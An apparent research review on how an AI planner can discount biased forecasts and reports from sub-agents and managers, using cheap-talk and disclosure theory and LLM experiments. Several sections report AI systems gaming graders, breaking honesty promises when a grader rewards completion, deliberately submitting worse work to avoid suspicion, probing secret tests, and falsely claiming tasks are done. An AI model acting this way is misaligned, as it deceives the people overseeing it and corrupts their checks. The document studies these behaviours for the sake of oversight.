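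The reasoning models may have been capable of strategic vagueness. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the best vague strategy divides the scale into, the reasoning models stated one of the correct ranges in 20% to 99% of their messages, compared with at most 0.5% for the models without reasoning. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models have the strategic ability but don't use it unless asked. But the researchers had revealed both that the best strategy was vague and how vague to be, so the models may be able to complete such a calculation without being able to come up with it themselves.

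The firm's planner can easily correct the exaggeration while it lasts. But a division that wants more from its agent can put the hint in the agent's instructions, and the planner may then get a report that it can't reverse.

### Do their aims stay the same?

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had AI agents bid for shares of a resource. Each agent pays its bid $x$ and receives the share $x/X$, where $X$ is the sum of all bids. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2, selfish bidding leads both to bid 0.5. Each gets half the resource, worth 1, and makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, they still get half each, but each agent's profit rises to 0.9.

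When the prompt told agents to maximise their profit in the current round only, they settled on the selfish bids. When it gave them ten rounds and explained that lower bids would help everyone, they lowered their bids and kept them low. Yao and colleagues emphasise the agents' tendency to cooperate, but this prompt recommended cooperation and told the agents to punish a rival who exploited them. Cooperation over many rounds can also be self-interested. When the prompt didn't mention the number of rounds, the agents seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, which is more worrying for anyone designing a rule.

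If the firm divided its budget by such bids, a few words in the divisions' prompts could determine whether their agents competed or colluded to keep bids low. The firm would need to retest the scheme when a division rewrote its prompt, even if the scheme had passed with the earlier prompts.

Aims that come from training may be even less consistent. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an essay by the AI safety group Redwood Research, says that current models routinely hardcode test answers and play down problems to score well, but that this misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent.

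### Training that rewards good grades

A model that cares about honest work and a model that cares only about its grade behave alike as long as the grader rewards honest work. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs about the grader by training each copy further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers did not state these preferences in the prompt because models often recognise such a prompt as a test.

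The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the copies could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor to be honest. They repeated the experiment with versions of o3 from earlier and later in one reinforcement-learning run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
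|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewards completion. It became honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. It often spelled out the choice in its reasoning, so these broken promises were deliberate.

To check whether later versions were simply more responsive to any document, the researchers used matters of coding style with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly followed the grader over users, leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed much less. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests had a similar effect. The average shift in behaviour towards the grader's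 preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The trend also may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after a similar kind of training.

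The variety of training may affect how much a model seeks reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with computing power held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at one kind of task. Training can reinforce a trick specific to that task up to 10,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, training can reinforce each specific trick at most 100 times, but it can still reinforce working out what the grader wants up to 10,000 times. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a toy model, contains the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is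 varied enough. Nobody has shown that variety explains the difference between o3 and Olmo.

Incentive schemes may still work on a reward-seeking sub-agent, because it responds to being scored. If it treats the planner's scoring rule as its grader, a rule that rewards accuracy could make it more accurate. But it may instead write to satisfy the graders used in its training, or whatever checks the planner can run. The firm needs to test whether its own rule changes the agent's reports.

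### Reports of work that nobody did

The most common misreport a planner gets from sub-agents may be a false claim that a task is complete. Some of the agents that hid skipped files in the tests by Smyth and colleagues may simply have lost track of a long list. A planner can separate error from interest by looking at the direction of the mistakes. An agent that merely loses track should sometimes report skipping a file that it read. If nearly all its mistakes make the work look more complete, forgetfulness is a poor explanation, although the agent may be repeating a habit from training rather than planning to deceive.

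Training could teach a sub-agent to misreport without anyone intending it. If a model's evaluation of its own work affects its reward, the easiest way to score well is to report success. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports experiments with four training games that contained loopholes, one of them in how a model evaluates its own work. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

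Some cases are clearly deliberate. Højmark and colleagues cite the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos model. It describes a model that gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A planner watching only for exaggerated success would miss this. Højmark and colleagues also cite the evaluation group METR, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. A planner that lets sub-agents submit drafts and see the scores gives them a similar opportunity.

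An agent's written reasoning can reveal an intention, as it did with Mythos, but finding none there is only weak evidence that the agent has none. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs of attention to a grader, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned grading and the model hadn't written about it.

There is little public evidence on how often a coordinating model accepts a false report of completed work. The 80.4% rate that Smyth and colleagues measured describes the reports, not how planners respond to them, but it allows a rough estimate of what happens when a planner accepts every report that states no gap. Suppose a sub-agent skips files in 30 of every 100 reviews (an invented figure) and reports accurately on the other 70. At the measured rate, about 24 of the 30 incomplete reviews will look complete. The planner will then accept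 94 reviews, about a quarter of them incomplete. It can catch many of the incomplete ones with little effort if the surrounding software records which files the agent opened, though an agent can open a file without reading it.

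## How much an unverifiable report can convey

If no log shows which files a sub-agent opened, the planner has only the agent's word that it read them. The planner also can't check whether a manager really expects the sales they forecast for next month. Economists call a message *cheap talk* when the sender gives up nothing to send it and nobody can verify it. Ignoring all such messages from interested parties wastes information. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a biased informant can still tell the truth credibly, as long as the message is vague enough.

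### Why a rough answer can be believed

Suppose the planner knows only that the northern region will sell between 0 and 200 units, and thinks every figure in that range equally likely. The manager knows the exact figure. The planner wants production to match it, while the manager wants production to be 16 units higher. Each one's loss grows with the square of the gap between actual production and the level they want. The manager's bias $b$ is 16 units out of 200, or 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave their AI advisers these payoffs.

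If the planner believes exact figures, a manager who expects 100 will report 116. If the planner then subtracts 16, the manager will report 132, just as dividing by 1.4 led to a report of 196.

If the planner accepts only the words "low", "medium" and "high", and produces a fixed quantity for each, the manager can no longer add 16 units. The smallest possible lie raises production by a whole step, which may put it further above what the manager wants than an honest report would leave it below.

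The steps have to be the right size. Let $t_j$ be the boundary between two neighbouring ranges, and let $a_j$ and $a_{j+1}$ be the quantities the planner makes for them, which are the midpoints of the ranges. A manager whose demand lies exactly on the boundary must be indifferent between the two quantities, or else managers just to one side of it would lie. The quantity that this manager wants must therefore lie halfway between them:

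$$t_j+b=\frac{a_j+a_{j+1}}{2}$$

Putting in the midpoints shows that each range must be longer than the one below it by $4b$. If the lowest range has length $\ell_1$, then $N$ ranges fill the scale when

$$N\ell_1+2N(N-1)b=1$$

The lowest range must have positive length, so $N$ different messages are possible only if $2N(N-1)b<1$. With $b=0.08$, the left side is 0.96 for three messages and 1.92 for four, so the manager can credibly use at most three. The boundaries between the three ranges are at about 0.013 and 0.347.

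| Message | Sales the manager expects | Planner makes |
|---|---|---|
| low | 0 to 3 | 1 |
| medium | 3 to 69 | 36 |
| high | 69 to 200 | 135 |

A manager who expects 60 would like the planner to make 76. "Medium" yields 40 too few and "high" yields 59 too many, so the manager does better by truthfully reporting "medium". The ranges widen towards the top because managers are always tempted to claim more. "High" has to lead to an order too large for managers with modest prospects, or they would use it too.

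As the bias grows, the manager can credibly use fewer distinct messages. A bias of 2 units allows seven, but a bias of 50 units, where $b$ reaches 1/4, doesn't allow even two. Suppose "low" meant almost no sales and "high" meant anything else, so that the planner would make almost nothing after "low" and about 100 units after "high". With a bias of 50, a manager expecting no sales would want 50 units and be indifferent between the two messages. A manager expecting any sales would want more than 50 and say "high", so the planner would make about 100 units regardless of expected sales.

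With no report, the planner in the 16-unit example would typically miss by 58 units (the root of the average squared error). Three messages reduce this to 32 units and two would reduce it to 33, so the tiny "low" range helps very little.

The manager also loses from this vagueness. With three messages, the outcome is typically 36 units away from the quantity the manager wants. That gap would be 16 units if the manager could commit in advance to reporting exactly. Both sides would gain from such a commitment, but the manager cannot make it through talk alone.

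None of this guarantees that the two sides will reach the informative arrangement. If the planner ignores every message, the manager has no reason to choose words carefully, and if the words mean nothing the planner is right to ignore them. Economists call this outcome babbling, and it is always possible in the model. (Crawford and Sobel's proof that the informative arrangements exist contained some errors. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, repaired it, and the theorem stands.)

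### Should the planner ask for a category or a figure?

A planner may learn more by asking "low, medium or high?" than by asking for a number, since a manager who has to give a number has no reason to stop at any particular exaggeration. But the planner can't simply make the categories equal in size. If it divided the scale into equal thirds and made 33, 100 or 167 units, managers would claim "medium" once they expected more than 51, although that range officially starts at 67, and "high" once they expected more than 117 instead of 133.

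In the theory, a message matters only for its effect on production, so its wording is irrelevant. A planner could accept numbers and treat everything above 69 as "high". Asking for a category just makes it obvious to both sides how the planner will use the answer.

Reporting ranges instead of exact values wastes information when the informant exaggerates in a regular way, as the AI advisers did in the benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues. Telling the models how many ranges the theory allows made their messages less informative in 30 of 32 combinations of model and bias, and raised their own losses in 29. Vagueness doesn't help when the receiver has already learned to subtract the right amount. It becomes useful when the informant would respond to the subtraction by exaggerating more, and nobody has yet shown how these models behave in that case.

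### Asking several informants

The planner could also ask the northern region's product manager, who wants extra stock too. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied two fully informed experts who speak in turn, the second after hearing the first. If both are biased in the same direction, the planner gains nothing by consulting both instead of only the less biased one. If their biases are opposed, as with a sales manager who wants more stock and a finance manager who wants less, consulting both always helps. Letting them rebut each other can reveal the whole truth if neither is too biased.

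Like-minded informants may all exaggerate even when the planner asks them separately. Suppose a product manager and a sales manager submit sealed figures, and the planner uses the lower one. If the product manager honestly reports 100, the sales manager gains nothing by reporting 116, because the planner still makes 100. But the sales manager also loses nothing by exaggerating, and gains if the product manager exaggerates too. Two managers who suspect each other of inflating will therefore both inflate, without conspiring.

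*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows how a planner with more than one quantity to choose can get the whole truth from informants. The planner lets each informant influence only the part of the decision on which the two of them want the same thing.

Say the region will sell 60 standard and 40 deluxe units. The sales manager wants 20 extra units of each model. The product manager, who is responsible for the deluxe model, wants 20 extra deluxe units and no extra standard ones. The planner asks the product manager for total sales and the sales manager for deluxe sales, then subtracts deluxe sales from the total to decide how many standard units to make.

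If the product manager reports a total of 100, the sales manager can change only how the 100 divide between the two models. The sales manager wants more of both equally, so he or she has no reason to shift units from one to the other and honestly reports 40 for the deluxe model. With the deluxe figure fixed at 40, a higher total would add only standard units, which the product manager doesn't want, so the product manager honestly reports 100.

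The biases can be any size as long as they point in different directions. The planner also has to know those directions and keep the informants from coordinating their answers. If the sales manager secretly preferred deluxe units because they carry a higher commission, the split would be wrong and nothing in the reports would reveal it.

### Evidence that the informant can withhold

Some reports come with proof, such as signed orders attached by a manager or test output attached by a sub-agent. Economists model this case by assuming that informants can hide evidence but can't forge it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) is one of the two founding papers on this case, and its conclusion is much more optimistic than the cheap-talk result.

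Suppose every manager can prove their region's true demand and wants as much production as possible. If the planner assumed average demand of 100 for a silent region, any manager with demand above 100 would prove it. Only regions below 100 would stay silent, so the planner should assume 50 for them. Managers with demand above 50 would then show their proof, the planner should lower its assumption to 25, and the same steps would repeat. In the end, every manager discloses except the one whose region has the lowest demand, and the planner can safely assume the lowest possible demand for any region that stays silent.

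The argument depends on the planner knowing that the evidence exists. If half the managers have no proof, silence no longer shows that a manager is hiding low demand. The planner's best estimate for a silent region is then about 83 units on the 0–200 scale. Managers with proof of lower demand stay silent and are mistaken for managers without proof. Regions without proof are also undersupplied, because they get about 83 units when their demand averages 100.

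Other conditions can fail too. Preparing proof may cost more than the extra production is worth, or the orders may contain customers' secrets. The planner also has to know which way the informant wants to sway the decision, because a manager who wants a low quota hides good news instead of bad. And informants with a lot of evidence can choose which parts to show. Three signed orders prove that three customers ordered, but they reveal little about the other seventeen customers.

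A planner can often set up its sub-agents' work so that missing evidence is informative. If every programming agent has a tool that saves its test results, an agent that reports success without attaching them probably has something to hide or hasn't run the tests. If the planner only asks for evidence where available, the agent can say it had none, which is the same excuse as that of the managers who have no proof.

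### When lying has a cost

Cheap talk and unforgeable evidence are extremes. In practice, a manager who expects 100 can report 140, but may feel guilty, fear discovery or have to invent supporting figures. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, analysed the cases between these extremes, where an informant can say anything but suffers more for telling a bigger lie.

A simplified version shows how this restores the exact figure. Let the manager expect $\omega$, report $m$ and lose

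$$(a-\omega-b)^2+k(m-\omega)^2$$

where $a$ is the quantity produced and $k$ is the cost of lying. Suppose managers exaggerate by a constant amount and the planner subtracts it. Exaggerating further still brings the manager closer to the desired quantity, but each additional unit of lying costs more than the last. The two effects balance when the exaggeration is $b/k$. With a bias of 16 and $k=1$, the manager adds 16, the planner takes off 16, and production comes out right. Halving the cost of lying doubles the exaggeration to 32, and with no cost there is no stopping point, which is the cheap-talk problem again.

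So inflated reports can be fully informative, and a planner that punished every inflated figure as deception would misunderstand its informants. But reports become less informative near the top of the scale, where there isn't enough room to inflate them. A manager who expects 195 can't claim 211 if the region's capacity is known to be 200. In Kartik's model, some of the managers with the highest expectations always bunch together on the highest reports, however strongly lying is discouraged, and the planner can't tell them apart.

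The AI advisers that added exactly their bias fit this formula with $k=1$, but that doesn't prove they dislike lying, since they may just have stated the action they wanted. A firm can create a dependable cost of lying by paying for accuracy.

### Forecasts between strangers

People seem somewhat reluctant to lie, even when they would gain by it. In the laboratory studies that Hasani Balyani and colleagues review, people conveyed less information as interests diverged, as the theory predicts, but often more than the theory's most informative equilibrium allows.

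*Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (Özer, Zheng and Chen, 2011) describes the experiment closest to the planner's problem. A manufacturer sees a demand forecast and sends a report to a supplier, who then decides how much capacity to build. In the hardest of the four versions, the supplier pays 60 for each unit of capacity and receives 75 for each unit sold. The manufacturer earns 25 per unit sold and pays nothing for idle capacity.

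The forecast lay between 100 and 400, and actual demand could differ from it by up to 75 in either direction. Partners were anonymous and changed at random every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

In standard theory, the manufacturer's report can't convey even rough information here. The manager in the earlier example wanted 16 units too many but would have disliked 60 too many. A manufacturer never minds extra capacity, so one with a poor forecast will send whatever message brings the most capacity. The supplier should therefore ignore the reports and build about 159 units every time to maximise expected profit.

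People did communicate. In the original sessions, each extra unit in the forecast raised the manufacturer's report by 0.65 units on average, and each extra unit in the report raised the supplier's capacity by 0.63. Only eight people took part in that version, but Leider, Keppler and colleagues (2023) got similar results when they repeated it with 44 people at Michigan and 46 at Cornell (*Replication Report for “Trust in Forecast Information Sharing”*).

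The Michigan averages show how much this partial honesty helped suppliers. With a forecast of 250, manufacturers reported about 276 and suppliers built about 212 units, close to the 205 that would have been best if they had known the forecast, because their suspicion roughly offset the exaggeration. At a forecast of 150, however, suppliers built about 168 when 105 would have been best, and at 350 they built about 256 instead of 305. Manufacturers inflated low forecasts most, and suppliers couldn't tell which reports were the most inflated.

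Özer and colleagues attribute the cooperation to trust and trustworthiness, which they treat as matters of degree. Misjudgement by the reader can also support honesty. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2023) studied how forecasters report when evaluators judge them on their reports. Many forecasters told the truth even when misreporting would have served them better. The evaluators tended to mistake accuracy for truthfulness, which reduced the forecasters' incentive to misreport.

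### The same experiment with language models

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, ran nine operations-management experiments, including this one, on language models. For each of 11 models, they simulated 40 manufacturers and 40 suppliers over 30 rounds, with instructions to maximise profit. In 10 of the 11, as with human subjects, reports rose with forecasts and capacity rose with reports, but the strength of these responses varied greatly.

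| Participants | Rise in report per extra unit of forecast | Rise in capacity per extra unit reported |
|---|---|---|
| People, original | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| People, Cornell | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| People, Michigan | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.40 or 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.87 | 0.63 or 0.72 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
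| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.27 | 0.02 |

(The paper gives two different supplier figures for two of the models.)

A figure near 1 in the middle column doesn't prove honesty, since a model that always added 50 to the true forecast would also score 1. But Qwen 72B's reports were close to the true forecasts. A low figure doesn't prove strategic misreporting either. Llama 3B sent widely different reports for similar forecasts, which looks more like confusion.

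Most of the models responded to reports less than people did when playing the supplier. Qwen 72B responded more than people did, and often built more than a supplier who fully believed the reports would have built. Zhang and colleagues also found that the spread of the models' answers didn't match people's, partly because models tended to repeat one quantity. All these models are old, and none used a reasoning mode. The original paper may also have been in their training data.

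### Can the planner count on honesty when an AI agent writes the forecast?

An AI planner can probably get information from biased reports, as the planner did from the biased advisers in Hasani Balyani's benchmark. But it can't use the human figures to estimate how much an AI agent will exaggerate, because two models given the same forecast and instructions can differ more than the people at Michigan and Cornell did.

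A division can also choose which agent writes its forecasts. If one agent's forecasts bring in more stock than another's, the division has a reason to keep using that agent, whether or not anyone there has noticed that it exaggerates. The division can't change a manager's conscience as easily, but that conscience may matter less once the manager stops writing the forecast. Someone who would hesitate to type 140 while expecting 100 might be comfortable telling an agent to make sure the region doesn't run out.

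An agent's reluctance to lie may also change. When Højmark and colleagues changed what o3 believed about its grader, they changed what Kartik calls the cost of lying, even though the task stayed the same. A planner that kept subtracting the old amount for exaggeration would get the wrong answer.

Unlike a firm that relies on people, this firm can run the agent on past months for which it already knows the demand, with and without a stated bonus for higher stock, and compare the reports. A model that recognises the test may behave better than usual, so the firm should also require the manager to sign the agent's forecast, so that a person is again answerable for it.

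## How a planner should discount a biased report

If an informant always exaggerates by the same amount, as the AI advisers in Hasani Balyani's benchmark did, a planner can subtract that amount from each report. Most managers exaggerate less consistently. Suppose monthly demand in the northern region averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 20, and the region's manager knows each month's figure in advance. Before reporting it, the manager adds an average of 15 units, with a standard deviation of 10. This month the manager reports 140 units.

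This manager's reports average 115, so this one is 25 units higher than usual. Demand may be unusually strong, or the manager may have exaggerated more than usual. Suppose the planner raises its estimate of demand by $w$ units for every unit by which the report exceeds 115. If inflation is unrelated to demand, the planner's mean squared error is

$$400(1-w)^2+100w^2$$

where 400 and 100 are the variances of demand and inflation. The first term comes from real changes in demand that the planner ignores, and the second from changes in inflation that it mistakes for demand. The sum is smallest at $w=400/(400+100)=0.8$, which gives an estimate of

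$$100+0.8\,(140-115)=120$$

If demand and the manager's exaggeration both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the same answer. In months when the manager reports 140, demand averages 120.

| What the planner does with the report | Estimate if the report is 140 | Estimate if the report is 90 | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
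| takes it at face value | 140 | 90 | 18 |
| subtracts the average inflation | 125 | 75 | 10 |
| applies the Bayesian correction | 120 | 80 | 9 |

Subtracting 15 every time corrects very high reports too little, because they tend to come from months when the manager inflated heavily. The manager adds an average of 20 units when the report is 140, but only 10 when it is 90. Still, subtracting the average accounts for most of the improvement in this example. The weight on the report matters more if the manager's inflation is erratic. If the inflation has a standard deviation of 20, the right weight is 0.5, which cuts the typical error from 20, the error after subtracting the average alone, to 14.

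The estimate of 120 is still uncertain by about 9 units either way. Since a missing unit costs the firm €6 and a surplus one €4, the planner should make about 122.

### Where the numbers come from

If the planner has past reports and the sales that followed, it doesn't need to measure inflation separately. It can fit a straight line to the pairs, which in this example would be

$$\text{demand}=8+0.8\times\text{report}$$

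This is the same rule in another form, and it turns 140 into 120. With 24 months of records, the slope has a standard error of about 0.08. With six months, it is twice as large, so the planner could easily mistake a slope of 0.8 for 0.6 or 1.

The records should come from months when the manager had the same reasons to exaggerate as now. They also have to show demand. If the region ran out of stock and the firm arranged no special run, the sales figure shows only what was in the warehouse.

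For a new region, the planner can start from the company's average and move towards the region's own record as it grows. Suppose regions inflate by 15 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 between regions, and a new manager's first four reports show no inflation on average. If single reports vary by 10, the average of four is uncertain by 5. This equals the variation between regions, so the planner should weight the company's average and the region's record equally and expect inflation of 7.5. After a year of such reports, it should expect a little under 4.

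A planner with no record of inflation anywhere still has to guess at it, because taking reports at face value assumes that inflation is zero. Suppose it guesses 15, give or take 10. That uncertainty adds 100 to the variance of inflation, so the weight on the report falls to two-thirds and a report of 140 implies demand of 117. The less the planner knows about the manager's habits, the more it has to rely on earlier evidence about demand, such as last year's sales.

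### Poor information or a motive to mislead

Suppose the southern region has the same pattern of demand. Its manager has nothing to gain from exaggerating but forecasts poorly, making errors that average zero with a standard deviation of 10. These errors obscure demand as much as the northern manager's varying inflation does, so the weight is again 0.8. But the planner has no average inflation to subtract. A report of 140 from the south implies

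$$100+0.8\,(140-100)=132$$

compared with 120 from the north. (This assumes that the southern manager passes on a raw impression. A careful forecaster who has already moved the figure towards the usual level needs no correction.)

The planner should record motive and competence separately because they change for different reasons. A new bonus scheme might end the northern manager's inflation but would not fix the southern manager's errors, while better customer data would do the reverse. *Epistemic trust*, by Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, models how children might learn whom to believe by inferring an informant's knowledge and helpfulness separately.

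### Reasoning from what the speaker gains

Even without past reports, a planner may know what an informant stands to gain. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, show how a listener could use this knowledge. Their speaker recommends something, and the listener then takes an action $a$. The action brings the listener a reward $R_L(a)$ and the speaker a reward $R_S(a)$. The speaker cares about both, and values the action at

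$$\lambda R_L(a)+(1-\lambda)R_S(a)$$

The number $\lambda$ is the speaker's benevolence, which runs from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for someone purely altruistic. The speaker considers how a listener who takes advice literally would respond to each possible message $u$, works out the average value $V(u)$ of the resulting actions, and chooses a message with probability

$$P(u)\propto e^{\beta V(u)}$$

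A higher $\beta$ means the speaker more reliably picks the message with the higher value. A vigilant listener uses this model of the speaker to estimate how likely the speaker would have been to give this advice if the recommended action were good for the listener, and how likely if it were bad, then applies Bayes' rule to infer which is true.

Say the head of Division A recommends one of two machines to the planner. Only one of them suits the firm, and the planner initially thinks either equally likely. The right machine is worth 1 to the firm and the wrong one nothing. The division head may also receive a bonus worth 1 if the firm buys the first machine. With $\beta$ set at 4, a recommendation of the first machine should leave the planner with these probabilities that it is the right one:

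| Benevolence of the division head | No bonus | Bonus for the first machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 66% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 92% |

The bonus makes a fairly selfish speaker's advice almost worthless but hardly affects a benevolent speaker's advice. Advice against the speaker's own interest is very persuasive. If a division head with a benevolence of 0.5 recommends the second machine despite the bonus, the planner should be 97% sure that the second machine is right.

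*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) compares the model with people's judgments. In the first experiment, 626 American adults judged recommendations for a credit card, a house or a medicine. For example, a stranger, a neighbor, a close friend or a romantic partner recommended the card and received a bonus of $0 to $1,000. The model's predictions correlated with people's average judgments at 0.94 or higher in all three settings. But a crude rule that subtracts the speaker's incentive from their benevolence explained the individual answers equally well.

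The second experiment, with 555 people, separated the two. This time the speaker and listener gained together, for example by splitting the bonus for the credit card. Larger bonuses now made people trust the advice more, as the model predicts, while the crude rule predicted less trust. (The analysis left out 83 people who hadn't understood that the rewards went together.)

Discounting every report from someone with money at stake is a crude rule for a planner. If a regional manager receives a share of profit after the cost of unsold stock, a larger share makes the forecast more credible, because unsold stock reduces the manager's own pay. Wu and colleagues used the same model as the standard for judging how vigilant language models are.

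### Why a correction changes the reports

The northern manager will eventually notice how the planner uses the reports. Suppose the manager always wants more stock but, as in Kartik's model of lying costs, finds each additional unit of exaggeration harder to defend than the last. Reporting one more unit raises production by $w$, the planner's weight, so a higher weight leads to more exaggeration:

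$$\text{inflation}=w\,g$$

Here $g$ is a personal *gaming factor*, which is high for managers who badly want stock or find exaggeration easy. Suppose $g$ averages 18.75 across managers and months, with a variance of 156.25. At a weight of 0.8, inflation then averages 15 with a standard deviation of 10, as in the earlier example.

If the planner starts with a weight of 1, managers inflate more erratically than before, and a line fitted to their reports has a slope of only 0.72. The planner adopts this weight, managers inflate less in response, and the next slope is 0.83. Further rounds give 0.79, then 0.81, and the weight settles at 0.8, the solution of

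$$w=\frac{400}{400+156.25\,w^2}$$

At that weight the planner's rule is the best response to the reports, and the reports are the managers' best response to the rule.

Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) derived an equation of this form for company earnings, and *Reporting Bias* (Nguyen, 2015) sets out the derivation step by step. In the model, a manager reports earnings to investors who don't know how much the manager gains by moving the share price. A bias that investors can predict does no harm, just as constant exaggeration does none in Kartik's model. The reports lose information only because the manager's motive varies in a way investors can't see.

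Average inflation is a poor measure of how informative reports are. If the planner knew that every regional manager's gaming factor was exactly 18.75, it could give reports full weight. Inflation would then be 18.75, and the reports would reveal everything. When the factor is uncertain, inflation averages only 15, but the reports reveal less. Managers also don't necessarily benefit from being able to exaggerate. Nguyen shows that they gain on average only if the variance of their gaming factor exceeds the square of its mean. With the northern region's numbers it doesn't (156 against 352), so managers would on average be better off if nobody could inflate, because exaggerating takes effort and the planner subtracts most of the exaggeration.

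In 2006 the US Securities and Exchange Commission required companies to disclose much more about how they pay executives, including the performance targets behind bonuses. This made it possible to test whether reports are more useful when readers know more about the reporter's motives. *Uncertainty in Managers' Reporting Objectives and Investors' Response to Earnings Reports* (Ferri, Zheng and Zou, 2017) compared companies with financial years ending in December, which had to comply first, with companies whose years ended in September, October or November. Once investors could see the pay terms, share prices responded about 20% more strongly to earnings surprises than before, relative to the comparison group.

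The same comparison a year earlier showed no such difference, which makes a coincidence less likely. The increase appeared only among profitable companies. Loss-making companies may rely more on subjective judgments of performance that a disclosure can't explain. A firm can easily apply this finding by giving its planner each manager's bonus terms.

### Committing to a lower weight

The planner can do better than 0.8 if it takes the managers' response into account when it chooses the weight. Substituting $w g$ for inflation changes the mean squared error to

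$$400(1-w)^2+156.25\,w^4$$

(The planner still subtracts the average inflation at that weight.) At a weight of 0.8 this comes to 80. The minimum is 73, at a weight of about 0.71.

Frankel and Kartik (2019) prove in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that this holds generally in models of this kind. Starting from the self-consistent weight, a small reduction by itself adds almost no error, because the planner was already making the best use of the reports. The reduction also makes managers exaggerate less, so all their reports become more informative. In the example, lowering the weight to 0.71 makes the reports informative enough that the best reading of them would leave an error of 67, down from 80. The planner's actual error is about 7 higher than that, because it gives the reports less weight than they now deserve.

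Those 7 points will be tempting to recover. Once managers have adapted to a weight of 0.71, a line fitted to their reports has a slope of 0.83, and a planner that switched to this weight would have a smaller error until managers noticed. Then inflation would rise again and the weight would drift back to 0.8. An AI planner that refits its correction every month will do this automatically. To keep the benefit, the firm has to fix the weight in advance, tell the managers and leave it unchanged, even when the latest data seem to justify a higher one.

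The gain is modest in this example, but Frankel and Kartik show that it can be very large when the managers with the weakest demand are also the best at gaming. The gain also depends on why managers stop exaggerating. A manager who wants exactly 140 units and finds lying easy will respond to a lower weight with a higher report, like the one who wrote 196 to offset a division by 1.4. Lowering the weight helps with managers who always want more and stop only when the exaggeration becomes too hard to defend.

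*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) studies how to make a decision-maker give low weight to information that people can distort, when it can't commit to doing so itself. An intermediary combines several pieces of information into one score and passes on only the score. The best score underweights some pieces, to discourage people from distorting them, and overweights others, so that it is still right on average. The decision-maker would undo this weighting if it saw the separate pieces, but it can't work them out from the score. A firm could have a separate program combine each manager's forecast with, say, the region's customer enquiries, and show the planner only the result. The score must draw on at least two sources, because a planner can easily reverse a score based on the forecast alone. According to Ball, a planner that can commit to a rule does better still.

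All of these calculations require an estimate of how strongly people respond to a rule, and a firm may not have one. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, estimated this in an experiment in Kenya. They built a phone app that recorded how people used their phones and predicted traits such as income, much as some digital lenders assess borrowers. An earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reports 1,557 participants. The researchers first paid people at random to change particular habits and found, for instance, that people could change their outgoing messages more easily than their incoming ones. They then built a prediction rule that anticipated these changes, and offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, say, high earners.

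The rule that anticipated gaming was more accurate on average than a standard one. When participants learned how the rules worked, the standard rule's performance fell by 23%, compared with 9.3% for the rule that anticipated gaming, though both estimates have wide margins of error. This matters for a planner whose commitment works only if it announces the weight it gives reports. Björkegren and colleagues warn that a rule that anticipates gaming could perform much worse than a standard one if its assumptions about people's responses are wrong. A firm could test its assumptions by offering a few randomly chosen regions a bonus for holding more stock and measuring how much their forecasts rise.

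### Averaging several reports

Sometimes several informants report on the same thing. Suppose five regional managers each forecast how many units of a new product an average region will sell. The true figure is 100, and honest forecasts would be 96, 98, 100, 102 and 104, but some managers add 40 to theirs. The planner could use the mean, the median (the middle forecast) or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest.

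| Managers who add 40 | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| one (the manager who expects 100) | 108 | 102 | 101 |
| two (100 and 102) | 116 | 104 | 114 |
| three (98, 100 and 102) | 124 | 138 | 127 |
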